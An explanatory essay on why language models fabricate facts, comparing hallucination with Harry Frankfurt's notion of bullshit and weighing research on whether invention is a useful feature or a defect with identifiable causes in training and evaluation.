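# Fabrication by Language Models: Feature or Defect, and the Comparison with Frankfurt's Bullshit

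## How language models come to invent, and what Frankfurt meant by bullshit

Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products. They learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, which is enough to let them write. A language model can write a sound summary of the causes of the First World War, and it can just as easily write, in the same tone, a reference to a book that does not exist. People disagree about this second ability. Some hold that it is the same ability as the first and the source of most of the models' usefulness. Others treat it as a fault whose causes engineers can identify and reduce. A third group, many of them philosophers, say that the models produce bullshit in the technical sense that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in 1986, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

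### How the models produce text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely how likely that token is to come next. A simple procedure then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model takes the longer text and computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the loop runs until the procedure picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps:

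P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given".

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The program starts with random values for billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a passage of text, computes probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual token slightly more probable. As this process repeats over a good part of the internet, the numbers come to capture grammar, style and many facts, because all of these help with prediction. Nobody writes the facts in by hand, and researchers can trace only part of how a finished model arrives at any particular probability.

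The picking step has a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that after the words "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and gives "Lyon" and "a" 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Paris" drops to about 0.83. At 0.5, it rises to about 0.9998, and as the temperature approaches zero, the procedure picks the most probable token every time. Higher temperatures produce more varied prose and more mistakes.

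This loop has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the world. The model produces "Paris" because, in the training text, "Paris" follows those words and similar ones far more often than anything else does. People who write about France mostly know its capital, so the text is reliable on this point, and the model is reliable as a result.

Some facts appear rarely or never in the training text. In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply in day-month form only if it knew. In three attempts the model output 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but the true date is in autumn. OpenAI's post about the same research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's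 doctoral dissertation.

A model produces a birthday by the same process that yields "Paris". When asked for the date in digits, a trained model has plenty to go on for the form of the reply (two digits for the day, a hyphen, two digits for the month) but almost nothing that favours one date over another. The probability is spread over many dates and the picking step selects one of them, which would explain why the three answers differed. If the spread were perfectly even, the chance of a right answer would be about 1 in 365. Setting the temperature to zero would make the program give the same date every time, but that date would still very probably be wrong.

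The birthday prompt also allowed the model to abstain by answering "I don't know." A model splits probability between that answer and the possible dates. In these runs it gave dates, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the statistics of pretraining and to tests that reward guessing.

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues documents. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may answer or it may write more geography quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. Many assistants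 also have tools such as a search engine, and software adds the results to the text the model is continuing.

All this changes the probabilities, sometimes drastically. An assistant that can search may find the birthday and copy it. But the loop of predicting and picking is the same, and the supported and invented answers it produces can look exactly alike.

### Fabrication, error and lying

The false birthdays are usually called *hallucinations*, which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Fabrication* is a more neutral term for producing specific, plausible content that nothing the model has learned or been given supports. If one of the three dates had happened to be right, it would still have been a fabrication, but not a hallucination. When a model repeats a popular mistake from its training text, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China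 is visible from the Moon, the result is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition but not a fabrication, because the model didn't invent it. Fabrication can also be acceptable, as when a user asks an assistant to supply a birthday for a character in a novel.

The older terms for people's false statements distinguish them by what the speaker believes and intends. Suppose a man tells a colleague that a mutual friend's birthday is 15 June, when it is in October. If he misread an old invitation, he has made an honest error, because he believes what he says and has some reason to. If he knows the correct date and wants her to miss the party, he is lying, which on the usual philosophical account means asserting something he believes to be false, normally so that she will believe it. If a brain injury left a gap in his memory and he is passing on, in good faith, a detailed false recollection that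 filled it, clinicians call this confabulation. Some writers prefer that word to "hallucination" for models as well, arguing that an invented date resembles a filled gap in memory more than seeing something that is not there.

Each of these human terms implies something about the speaker's mind, so applying one to a language model means taking a view on what in the program, if anything, functions as belief or intention. "Fabrication" doesn't require such a view, which is the main reason to prefer it while the question is open.

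Frankfurt was interested in another case, in which the man has no idea when his friend's birthday is and says "15 June" because a prompt, confident answer makes him look like a good friend. He would have been just as happy to say "3 July".

### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, sets out a theory of bullshit, which most people think they can recognise but hardly anyone had analysed. (The essay first appeared in the journal *Raritan* in 1986, was reprinted in a collection of Frankfurt's papers in 1988, and became a surprise bestseller as a small book in 2005.) He starts from the philosopher Max Black's definition of *humbug* as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying", typically of the speaker's own thoughts or feelings.

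Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically about the Founding Fathers and the divine guidance they received. The orator wants his listeners to think he is a patriot with deep feelings and a proper humility before God, and he does not much care what they conclude about the Founders. He is not lying, because he is not trying to make them believe anything about American history that he himself thinks false.

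Black's account is close to what Frankfurt means by bullshit, but Frankfurt thinks it misses the essential point, which he illustrates with an anecdote. In the 1930s Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. Wittgenstein called, and she croaked that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". He was disgusted and told her that she did not know what such a dog feels like.

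Frankfurt grants that the reaction is absurd, if it happened at all, and that Wittgenstein may have been joking. He still takes the complaint at face value. Pascal is not lying, because she does feel bad, and she has not made a mistake over some detail. Her description is too specific for what she knows. She knows that run-over dogs feel bad in some way, yet she claims to report one distinctive kind of bad feeling. As Wittgenstein sees it, her fault is that "she is not even trying" to get it right. Frankfurt generalises from her case and defines bullshit by the speaker's "indifference to how things really are".

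On the surface, fabrications by language models have the same excess of detail as Pascal's statement. A model with grounds only for "some day of the year" outputs "15 June".

Frankfurt argues that bullshit can be carefully made, although it looks like the opposite of the craftsmanship in some lines of Longfellow's that Wittgenstein liked, about builders who took care even over the parts no one would see. His examples are advertising, public relations and politics. These fields are full of bullshit, much of it produced by skilled people who use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get each word and image exactly right. They are meticulous about everything except truth. Fluent, polished text can therefore still be bullshit.

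Frankfurt also distinguishes bullshit from the talk in a bull session, where people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound and how others react. The speakers are as unconcerned with truth as bullshitters are, but they don't pretend to mean what they say, and nobody present takes their statements as settled beliefs. The distinction depends on this shared understanding, so a newcomer who takes the statements as sincere would be misled.

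Pretence is a large part of Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which he compares with bluffing and counterfeiting. A forged banknote may be a perfect copy. What is wrong with it, he writes, is "not what it is like, but how it was made". Bullshit may likewise be true. The bullshitter fakes things, "but this does not mean that he necessarily gets them wrong".

Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar, who must put a particular falsehood where the truth would otherwise be and make it fit the facts around it. To do that, the liar has to think he knows the truth and keep track of it as he works. Frankfurt quotes a character in Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, whose father taught him, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." A bullshitter isn't tied to a single point and will make up the surrounding facts too if he needs them. Frankfurt considers this work closer to art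 than to craft, with more room for improvisation.

The liar and the bullshitter also both hide something about themselves. The liar hides that he is steering us away from the facts as he understands them, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of what he says is "of no central interest to him". The bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing by passing for someone trying to inform us. Frankfurt compares this to a game in which the honest speaker and the liar play on opposite sides, while the bullshitter pays no attention to the game's demands.

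From this Frankfurt draws his best-known conclusion, that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He argues that a liar keeps the habit of paying attention to how things are, which a habitual bullshitter may lose. He offers no evidence for this claim about people's habits, and applying it to a program would require a further argument.

Frankfurt's explanation of why there is so much bullshit applies more easily to language models. He argues that people cannot help producing it when they have to speak on a subject they know too little about. He had in mind politicians, and citizens who feel a duty to hold opinions on everything. An assistant that people expect to answer any question is in a comparable position, at least from the outside.

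### Four conditions, and two that give way

Frankfurt never numbered his conditions. The philosopher Andreas Stokke has sorted them into four:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true.
2. She does not care what her audience comes to believe about the matter.
3. She means to deceive the audience about the fact that she is bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting excludes lying.

The orator satisfies the first three comfortably. Pascal does not. It is very hard to believe that she was trying to fool Wittgenstein about how much she knew of injured dogs, so either she was not bullshitting or the third condition is not necessary after all. Frankfurt uses her to introduce the essence of the thing and only afterwards makes the deception indispensable, and the two do not sit well together. (People who write about language models have since split the concept at this joint, into "soft"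 bullshit without the deceptive intention and "hard" bullshit with it.)

Frankfurt himself later conceded that a statement can be both bullshit and a lie. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, quote his remark about advertisers, who he presumes decide what to put in an advertisement without caring what the truth is. When they also happen to know that the claim is false, they are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well". Since a speaker can know that a claim is false and still not care about the truth, showing that a model in some sense registers a statement as false while producing it would not be enough to show that the output isn't bullshit.

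### Rival definitions

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen loved Frankfurt's essay when it first came out, but on rereading it he found that it fitted badly with the academic bullshit that bothered him most. In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), he argued that the word covers two different things. Frankfurt defines bullshit by the state of mind of the person who produces it. Cohen's kind is a property of the text itself, which is unclear and can't be made clear without changing what it said beyond recognition.

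Cohen offers a test that he credits to Arthur J. Brown. The reader adds or removes a "not" and sees whether the sentence becomes any less plausible. If it doesn't, the reader has not grasped any claim. Failing the test is enough to show that a sentence is unclear, but plenty of unclear writing might pass. Cohen's example comes from the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who describes dialectic as a form of explanation suited to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen says this sounds pretty good when read quickly. He adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. The example shows that, on Cohen's definition, someone who sincerely loves truth can produce bullshit without knowing it. Frankfurt's definition rules this out. A true statement made with complete indifference to its truth is bullshit for Frankfurt but not for Cohen.

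Poetry is an awkward case for Cohen, since good poems can be as hard to paraphrase as bad theory. He therefore requires that bullshit also lack the power to suggest fruitful thoughts. He does not want to excuse poems by appealing to the poet's intentions, because that would make the definition depend on states of mind again.

Cohen advises critics to criticise "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not". This is appealing when the producer is a machine whose inner states are in dispute. But Cohen concentrates on unclarity, and fabrications are not usually unclear. An invented date such as "15 June" is a clear statement, and adding "not" makes it much more plausible. It is closer to another kind of bullshit that Cohen mentions in passing, argument that is grossly insensitive to evidence.

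Frankfurt replied to Cohen the same year. The twentieth-anniversary edition of the book prints the reply as a postscript, and Prospect's review of that edition, *It's all bullshit* (2025), sets out his objections. Cohen had declined to say what "clear" means, and Frankfurt thought this made the definition depend on an undefined word. He also asked how unclear a text must be to qualify, and how anyone could tell that a text is unclear by its nature, when it might just be original, difficult and not yet understood by scholars. Brown's test partly meets the first objection, since a reader can apply it without a definition of clarity. It doesn't meet the last one, because a baffled reader of Hegel may find a sentence and its negation equally plausible, and Cohen did not think Hegel was a bullshitter.

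Cohen was mainly interested in academic bullshit, but he also criticised Frankfurt's account of the everyday kind. Thomas Carson attacked that account's central claim, that a bullshitter lacks concern for the truth of what he says. Carson describes a student who does not know the answer to an exam question. She knows that her teacher will give some credit if she seems to have misunderstood the question, and will take marks off for anything false. So she writes statements that she has carefully checked are true but that don't answer the question. Carson says she is bullshitting, even though she cares very much about the truth of every sentence. A padded CV is similar, since its author has to watch the facts closely to avoid outright lying.

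Frankfurt has some defence against this in his own text. He says that the bullshitter's eye is not on the facts "except insofar as they may be pertinent" to getting away with it, and the student is interested in truth only in that way. But if caring about truth for the sake of another goal does not count as caring, then a lot of everyday speech looks like bullshit, because people usually have other goals. Similarly, if training makes a model accurate because graders mark down errors, a critic could say that its accuracy is like the student's interest in truth.

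Stokke and Don Fallis argue instead that the bullshitter is indifferent to *inquiry*, the shared effort to settle questions by talking. At any moment, a conversation is addressing some question, such as whether it rains a lot in Chicago. Honest speakers and ordinary liars both try to get that question answered in a particular way, while the bullshitter isn't trying to get it answered at all. This account covers Carson's student, who writes true sentences without trying to answer the question in front of her.

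It also explains how lying and bullshitting can overlap. Stokke and Fallis imagine Frankfurt's orator telling the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after her research has convinced her it is false. She is lying because she asserts what she believes to be false. She is also bullshitting because she doesn't care what anyone concludes about Washington, and any story that made her look patriotic would do. In another example, Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he tells his friend Ben that he is having dinner with his mother. Jerry is lying but not bullshitting, because he needs Ben to accept a particular answer to the question of whether he is free.

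In between stands Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella and tells him, against her own belief, that it is always raining in Chicago at that time of year. Their earlier view makes her a plain liar like Jerry, since she does want Tom to accept a definite answer about the weather. Many people feel nonetheless that she is bullshitting him. The 2025 paper therefore tries out a different test, on which a speaker fails to be guided by the truth in saying something if both of these hold:

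- if she believed it to be true, she would say it for certain reasons;
- if she believed it to be false, she would say it for those same reasons.

Louise is not guided by the truth, because she would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella whatever she believed about the rain. Jerry counts as guided by it, because if he had really been due at his mother's, that would have been his reason for saying so.

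Stokke and Fallis acknowledge the objection that if Louise believed what she said about the rain, she might say it because it was true, and be pleased that it helped the sale. They answer that "you're just saying that to sell the umbrella" would be a fair rebuke to her even then, whereas the matching rebuke to a truthful Jerry would sound wrong. This answer relies on intuitions about what sounds right, and those may differ between people. The test is still more definite than "indifference", because it specifies what to vary (the speaker's belief) and what to look for (a change in her reasons). To apply it to a language model, one would first have to find something in the program that functions as a belief and something that functions as a reason.

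## The case that invention is what makes language models useful

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote a short rant about how to fix hallucination in large language models (LLMs), a question people kept asking him. He wrote that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" and called the models "dream machines". A prompt starts the dream, the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training text, and the result is usually useful. People say "hallucination" only when the result is false, although the model is doing what it always does. Karpathy put the search engine at the other extreme because it returns a stored document word for word. It never makes anything up, but he said it has a "creativity problem" because it never responds with anything new.

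Karpathy then grants that people who complain about hallucination mean they don't want a product like ChatGPT to make things up, and he agrees with them. He calls such a product an LLM assistant, a larger system built around a model, and lists ways to improve it: giving it relevant documents, comparing several of its answers to the same question, having it check its own drafts, reading signs of uncertainty from the model's internal activity, and connecting it to tools. He concludes that hallucination is the model's "greatest feature", while the assistant has a hallucination problem "and we should fix it".

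Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing, had put the point more bluntly that February, in a comment quoted by Simon Willison (2023): "Hallucinations = creativity." Parakhin wrote that developers could suppress hallucinations, but the chatbot then became "super-boring", because it kept answering "I don't know" or just read out search results. He wanted to change its overconfident tone instead. In *The Hallucination Problem*, a post for Northwestern University's centre on the safety of machine intelligence, the Northwestern computer scientist Kristian Hammond compares the models to skilled copywriters. If a copywriter's press releases read well but contain errors, he argues, the remedy is to supply better facts. He says a model given good facts is still hallucinating, but is "hallucinating the truth".

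Put in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system that only repeated its sources would be a search engine.
2. Writing a new sentence, story, program or hypothesis means going beyond the sources.
3. The mechanism that goes beyond the sources is the one that invents a reference.
4. So the tendency to invent is what makes the models valuable, and it is a mistake to treat it as a fault.

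### New sentences and new facts

The comparison with a search engine is fair enough, but a model can go beyond its sources with or without fabricating. When it translates a private letter, it writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, yet the letter supports everything in them. The sum 4,817 + 2,946 = 7,763 may never have appeared in print, but arithmetic supports it. Summaries and corrected grammar are similar, and so is much programming, where the code is new but the functions it calls have to exist. In all these cases the model does something a search engine can't, without fabricating anything.

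Stories need invented content, but it is less clear that hypotheses do. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), which describes a system for generating chemistry hypotheses, argues that since nobody has yet observed a novel hypothesis, "all novel hypotheses come from the class of hallucination". This treats "not yet observed" as if it meant "unsupported". Mendeleev had good grounds for predicting undiscovered elements from the gaps in his periodic table, even though nobody had observed them. A hypothesis is also presented as something to test, whereas the false birthdays in Kalai's example were given as answers to a factual question.

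Karpathy uses "hallucination" even more broadly, to cover everything a model writes, including the correct answer "Paris" and the reply "I don't know". His claim that hallucination is all the models do is true in that sense. But the word then no longer distinguishes invented references from real ones, which is the distinction the complaint was about.

### Does a shared mechanism mean shared value?

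If "mechanism" means the loop of predicting and picking tokens, then the same mechanism produces stories and false references, but also verbatim quotations. There is now some experimental evidence for a more interesting claim, that particular parts of a model contribute to both creative writing and false answers.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, studied two small models from 2024, one from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Meta's Llama series. They replaced the output of each internal component, one at a time, with its average, which removes whatever the component contributes to a particular text. They then measured how much less creative the model's short stories became. Next they repeated the procedure on factual questions, using the ten components that mattered most for creativity. Removing the text-specific contribution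 of several of these made the answers more accurate, and the improvement was clearly larger than when they did the same to 200 randomly chosen components.

In a second experiment they recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote unconventional stories and plain stories using the same cue words. They then subtracted the plain-story activity from the unconventional-story activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered trivia questions made it less accurate, and subtracting it made the model more accurate. The difference in activity between wrong and right trivia answers pointed in much the same direction as the difference between the two kinds of story. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the similarity was 0.74 in the Qwen model and 0.69 in the Llama model.

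This is decent evidence of overlap, at least in small models, but what the overlapping parts do is less clear. The prompts for unconventional stories included an instruction to avoid the obvious storyline, such as filling up a car when the given words were "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The experiment may therefore have isolated a tendency to avoid the obvious, which would tend to cause errors in trivia because the obvious answer is usually right.

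Even complete overlap would not show that false answers are valuable. A typist makes errors with the same fingers that type everything else, but that does not make the errors useful. Defenders of the feature view can reply that a typist could in principle stop making errors and keep typing, whereas a model that stopped fabricating would also lose its inventiveness. That claim needs evidence, and an early result is mixed. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) found that, of three methods of reducing hallucination, one raised the diversity of models' output, one lowered it and one barely changed it. If the claim is true, fabrication is worth accepting for the sake of inventiveness, but that would not make it good in itself.

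In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) looked for value in the false outputs themselves. Like some other writers, they prefer the word "confabulation", because they think these outputs resemble the human habit of making sense of things through stories. To test the idea, they took three existing datasets of dialogue responses labelled as hallucinated or not. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from other text, then used the probability it assigned to "story" as each response's narrativity score.

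| Collection | Who wrote the responses | Hallucinated (mean) | Truthful (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (the hallucinated ones) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated responses score as more story-like in all three collections, but the gap is large only where people wrote some or all of the responses. In HaluEval, the one collection where a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated responses, the difference is about a ninth of a standard deviation. It reverses at the 75th percentile, where hallucinated text scores 0.759 and truthful text scores 0.768. The data are therefore better evidence of how people embellish than of how language models do.

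Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like responses were more coherent. With over 65,000 observations, the link is statistically solid, but how story-like a response is explains almost none of the variation in coherence (the pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, is 0.004). They didn't test whether anyone benefits from a more story-like falsehood, and they say that settling this would take experiments with people. One virtue they cite is that stories persuade better than structured arguments, which would be a reason for more concern in a false answer about medicine.

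*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests the opposite. It gave the same 80 tasks to 79 models and scored each answer separately for novelty that the task permitted and for content that nothing in the task supported. The tasks included writing a story around a sheet of given facts and finding a new use for an object. Comparing seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods gave 189 pairings. Only 23 showed a link that remained after statistical controls, and in 22 of those the more imaginative models hallucinated less. For example, models that wrote more inventive stories from a fact sheet tended to add fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.66.

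Some of the negative correlation between imagination and hallucination comes from the definitions, because two of the three scoring methods reduce the credit for novelty when an answer breaks the task's rules or goes beyond its support. General ability also matters, since the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.09 once the researchers allowed for how capable each model was, although the 22 individual links held up. When people rated the same answers, the correlation was only −0.14. Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, which is much too strong for correlations of this kind. Their results do count against the idea that a more imaginative model must be less trustworthy.

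They are also compatible with the finding of shared components. Tang and colleagues compared different models, while Glazer and colleagues adjusted the same model up and down. These two kinds of comparison can give opposite results, just as fast typists may well make fewer errors than slow ones even though each typist makes more errors when hurrying.

### Where invention pays

The feature view is stronger for tasks where people want new ideas and can throw away the bad ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas for student products priced under $50, which MBA students had come up with in 2021, before chatbots were common, with 200 from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 generated half of its ideas after being shown examples of good ones. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product.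 On the resulting scale, the students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Having a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no significant difference, so GPT-4's advantage didn't come from how its ideas were written.

Only the best ideas matter here, because a company can easily discard the rest. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is excellent. The chance of finding at least one excellent idea among 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though nearly all of the 200 are useless to the company. This calculation assumes that the ideas are independent. GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students', so 200 of them amount to fewer than 200 independent attempts. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's,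 and that generating a thousand ideas instead of a hundred yields nearly as wide a range as people produce.

Raters also found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% against 41%), so greater novelty doesn't explain the model's advantage. It seems to have been better at combining familiar things into products people would buy, which is a different ability from making up a book that doesn't exist.

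Results from other studies are more modest. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and measured effects in standard deviations. AI working alone was about as creative as people (a difference of −0.05). People who used AI were somewhat more creative than people who didn't (0.27), but their ideas were much less varied (−0.86). *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which neither an ordinary chatbot nor one that offered suggestions improved the quality of people's ideas. Quality did improve when the model led the work. It also improved when the model asked people questions, which can help them without the model inventing anything.

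The hope for science is that hallucination might supply "a steady stream of novel conjectures", in the words of the review *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025). *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory trial of this idea. The team prompted GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that might together kill a line of breast cancer cells while sparing ordinary breast cells. It proposed twelve pairs of cheap non-cancer drugs, and the team found none of these pairs in the cancer literature. Three of the twelve scored higher for combined effect than the standard cancer treatments used for comparison. After the team gave GPT-4 these results, three of its next four pairs had positive scores.

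This is a real but small success. GPT-4 had chosen the comparison treatments itself, and one of the two scored below zero. Nobody tested random pairs of drugs or pairs an expert had picked, so it is hard to tell how much the model added. The researchers found support in earlier literature for three of the six pairs that did well in the second round of tests, so those three, at least, look more like educated guesses than fabrications.

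In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) compared invented content with accurate content. They asked seven models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule blocks HIV, and sometimes added a description written by a language model. Most of these descriptions were full of errors, yet they helped some of the models. One Llama model went from 41.7 to 57.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. With accurate descriptions from PubChem, a public chemistry database, it reached 64.1. Six of the seven models scored higher with accurate descriptions than with invented ones. The exception, Falcon3-Mamba, rose only to 53.7 with the best invented descriptions, still close to guessing.

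### The invented court case

The main objection to this argument is that a lawyer who asks an assistant for precedents wants cases that exist. A made-up case is worse than no answer, because it takes time to check and can do damage if nobody checks it. A brief also needs every citation to be real, unlike brainstorming, where one good idea is enough. If one citation in a hundred is invented, a brief with twenty citations has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one invented citation.

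Defenders can reply that a feature is always a feature for some purpose. A novelist, for example, may want the model to invent a court case, complete with a judge and a date. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that fabrication is always a malfunction, but it doesn't support the general claim that hallucination is the models' greatest feature. It leaves only the weaker claim that fabrication is useful in some tasks and harmful in others, which most people who call it a defect would accept.

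Karpathy tries to keep the stronger claim by separating the model from the assistant. This works well for a base model, whose only job is to predict text. For an unknown birthday, the best available prediction is an even spread over the year, so it is hard to say what the model has done wrong. But the assistant's job is to answer people's questions, and it can fail to do that.

However, the assistant isn't separate from the model. Search tools and answer-checking are outside the model, but post-training changes the model itself, and a tendency to guess at birthdays could come from post-training as easily as from pretraining. Almost everyone uses language models as assistants, so blaming the assistant also concedes most of what users were complaining about.

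A single request can call for both invention and accuracy. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to go beyond the literature in choosing pairs of drugs, but they write that inventing facts or references is not acceptable in science. For one pair, GPT-4's stated reason was that cimetidine, a heartburn drug, would help by reducing gastric acid, but the cells were in a laboratory dish, where there was no gastric acid to reduce.

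## The case that confident fabrication is a defect with known causes

There is a common-sense case for calling an assistant's fabrications a defect, whatever causes them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT added that the letters can mean different things, but none of the three abstained or asked where the user had seen them.

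Fabricated answers also make correct ones less useful, because both come in the same confident tone. Suppose an assistant supplies 100 references and five are invented. A reader who can't tell which five has to check all 100. If the assistant had marked ten as doubtful, including those five, the reader could have checked only the ten.

KDnuggets' *Why Do Language Models Hallucinate?* notes that a confident tone does the most harm when users can't easily verify a claim, as with medical or legal summaries. *New sources of inaccuracy* adds that users may assume an AI's text works like a traditional information source. One of its examples is Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription system, which put fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor reading such a transcript has no reason to suspect that a sentence in it was fabricated.

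On this argument, invention is a defect only when it passes for information. The argument does not establish what causes the defect. Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, proposed causes in a preprint in September 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that pretraining produces fabrications even from training text with no errors, and that the usual tests then reward developers for leaving them in.

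### From writing to judging

A language model can produce false statements even if its training text, unlike the internet, contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues assume such error-free text and prove that a model that would do badly at judging whether a given statement is valid must also do badly at writing valid statements.

The proof needs some notation:

- X is the set of plausible texts. It splits into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The numbers of texts in these sets are |V| and |E|.
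- p(x) is the probability of a text x in the source of the training data. Errors have probability zero.
- q(x) is the probability that the trained model writes x.
- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.

Now set up a test of judgement. A coin toss decides whether to show a text from the training source, which is always valid, or an error picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of texts that it judges wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

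err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the judge accepts, then δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model writes texts in T and how often the training source produces them.

The proof has two cases. If the judge accepts an error, that error turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training source. These mistakes add r/2 to err_iiv, because the coin picks the training source half the time. The model must write rejected texts at least r − δ of the time, by the definition of δ. Very few of those can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, are errors. Adding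 the two cases gives the theorem.

With a single unknown birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the real birthday, which makes err_iiv exactly one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%, and the true rate of 364/365 is very slightly higher.

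The factor of two comes from the coin toss. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a critical article by Wei Xing, attributes it to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another. But the proof doesn't depend on words or their order. The same bound would hold for a program that produced whole documents at once, provided it matched the training text in the way δ measures.

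### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The simplest model that never makes an error answers "I don't know" to everything. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the theorem against this model. Suppose, for example, that "I don't know" makes up 10% of the training text. The judge accepts that phrase and rejects the other 90%, so err_iiv is 0.45, and doubling it gives 0.9. But the model writes the phrase 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is also 0.9 and the two cancel. A model can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by having a large δ.

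Pretraining pushes in the other direction. It adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(x) over the training text. Take a model that puts 60% of its probability on the texts in T when only 50% of the training text falls there. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a number s, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss becomes

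L(s) = L(1) − p(T)·log s + log(1 + (s − 1)·q(T))

and its slope at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T), or 0.1. Making s slightly smaller than 1 therefore reduces the loss. As long as δ is above zero, some small adjustment of this kind improves the model's predictions, so a flexible enough model should end training with a δ close to zero.

This is a weak requirement. A model that gave every text in X the same probability would also have a δ of zero, without having learned anything. Full calibration requires a match at every level of probability, and δ measures the match at only one. Some evidence suggests that base models also meet stricter standards. The preprint *Why language models hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

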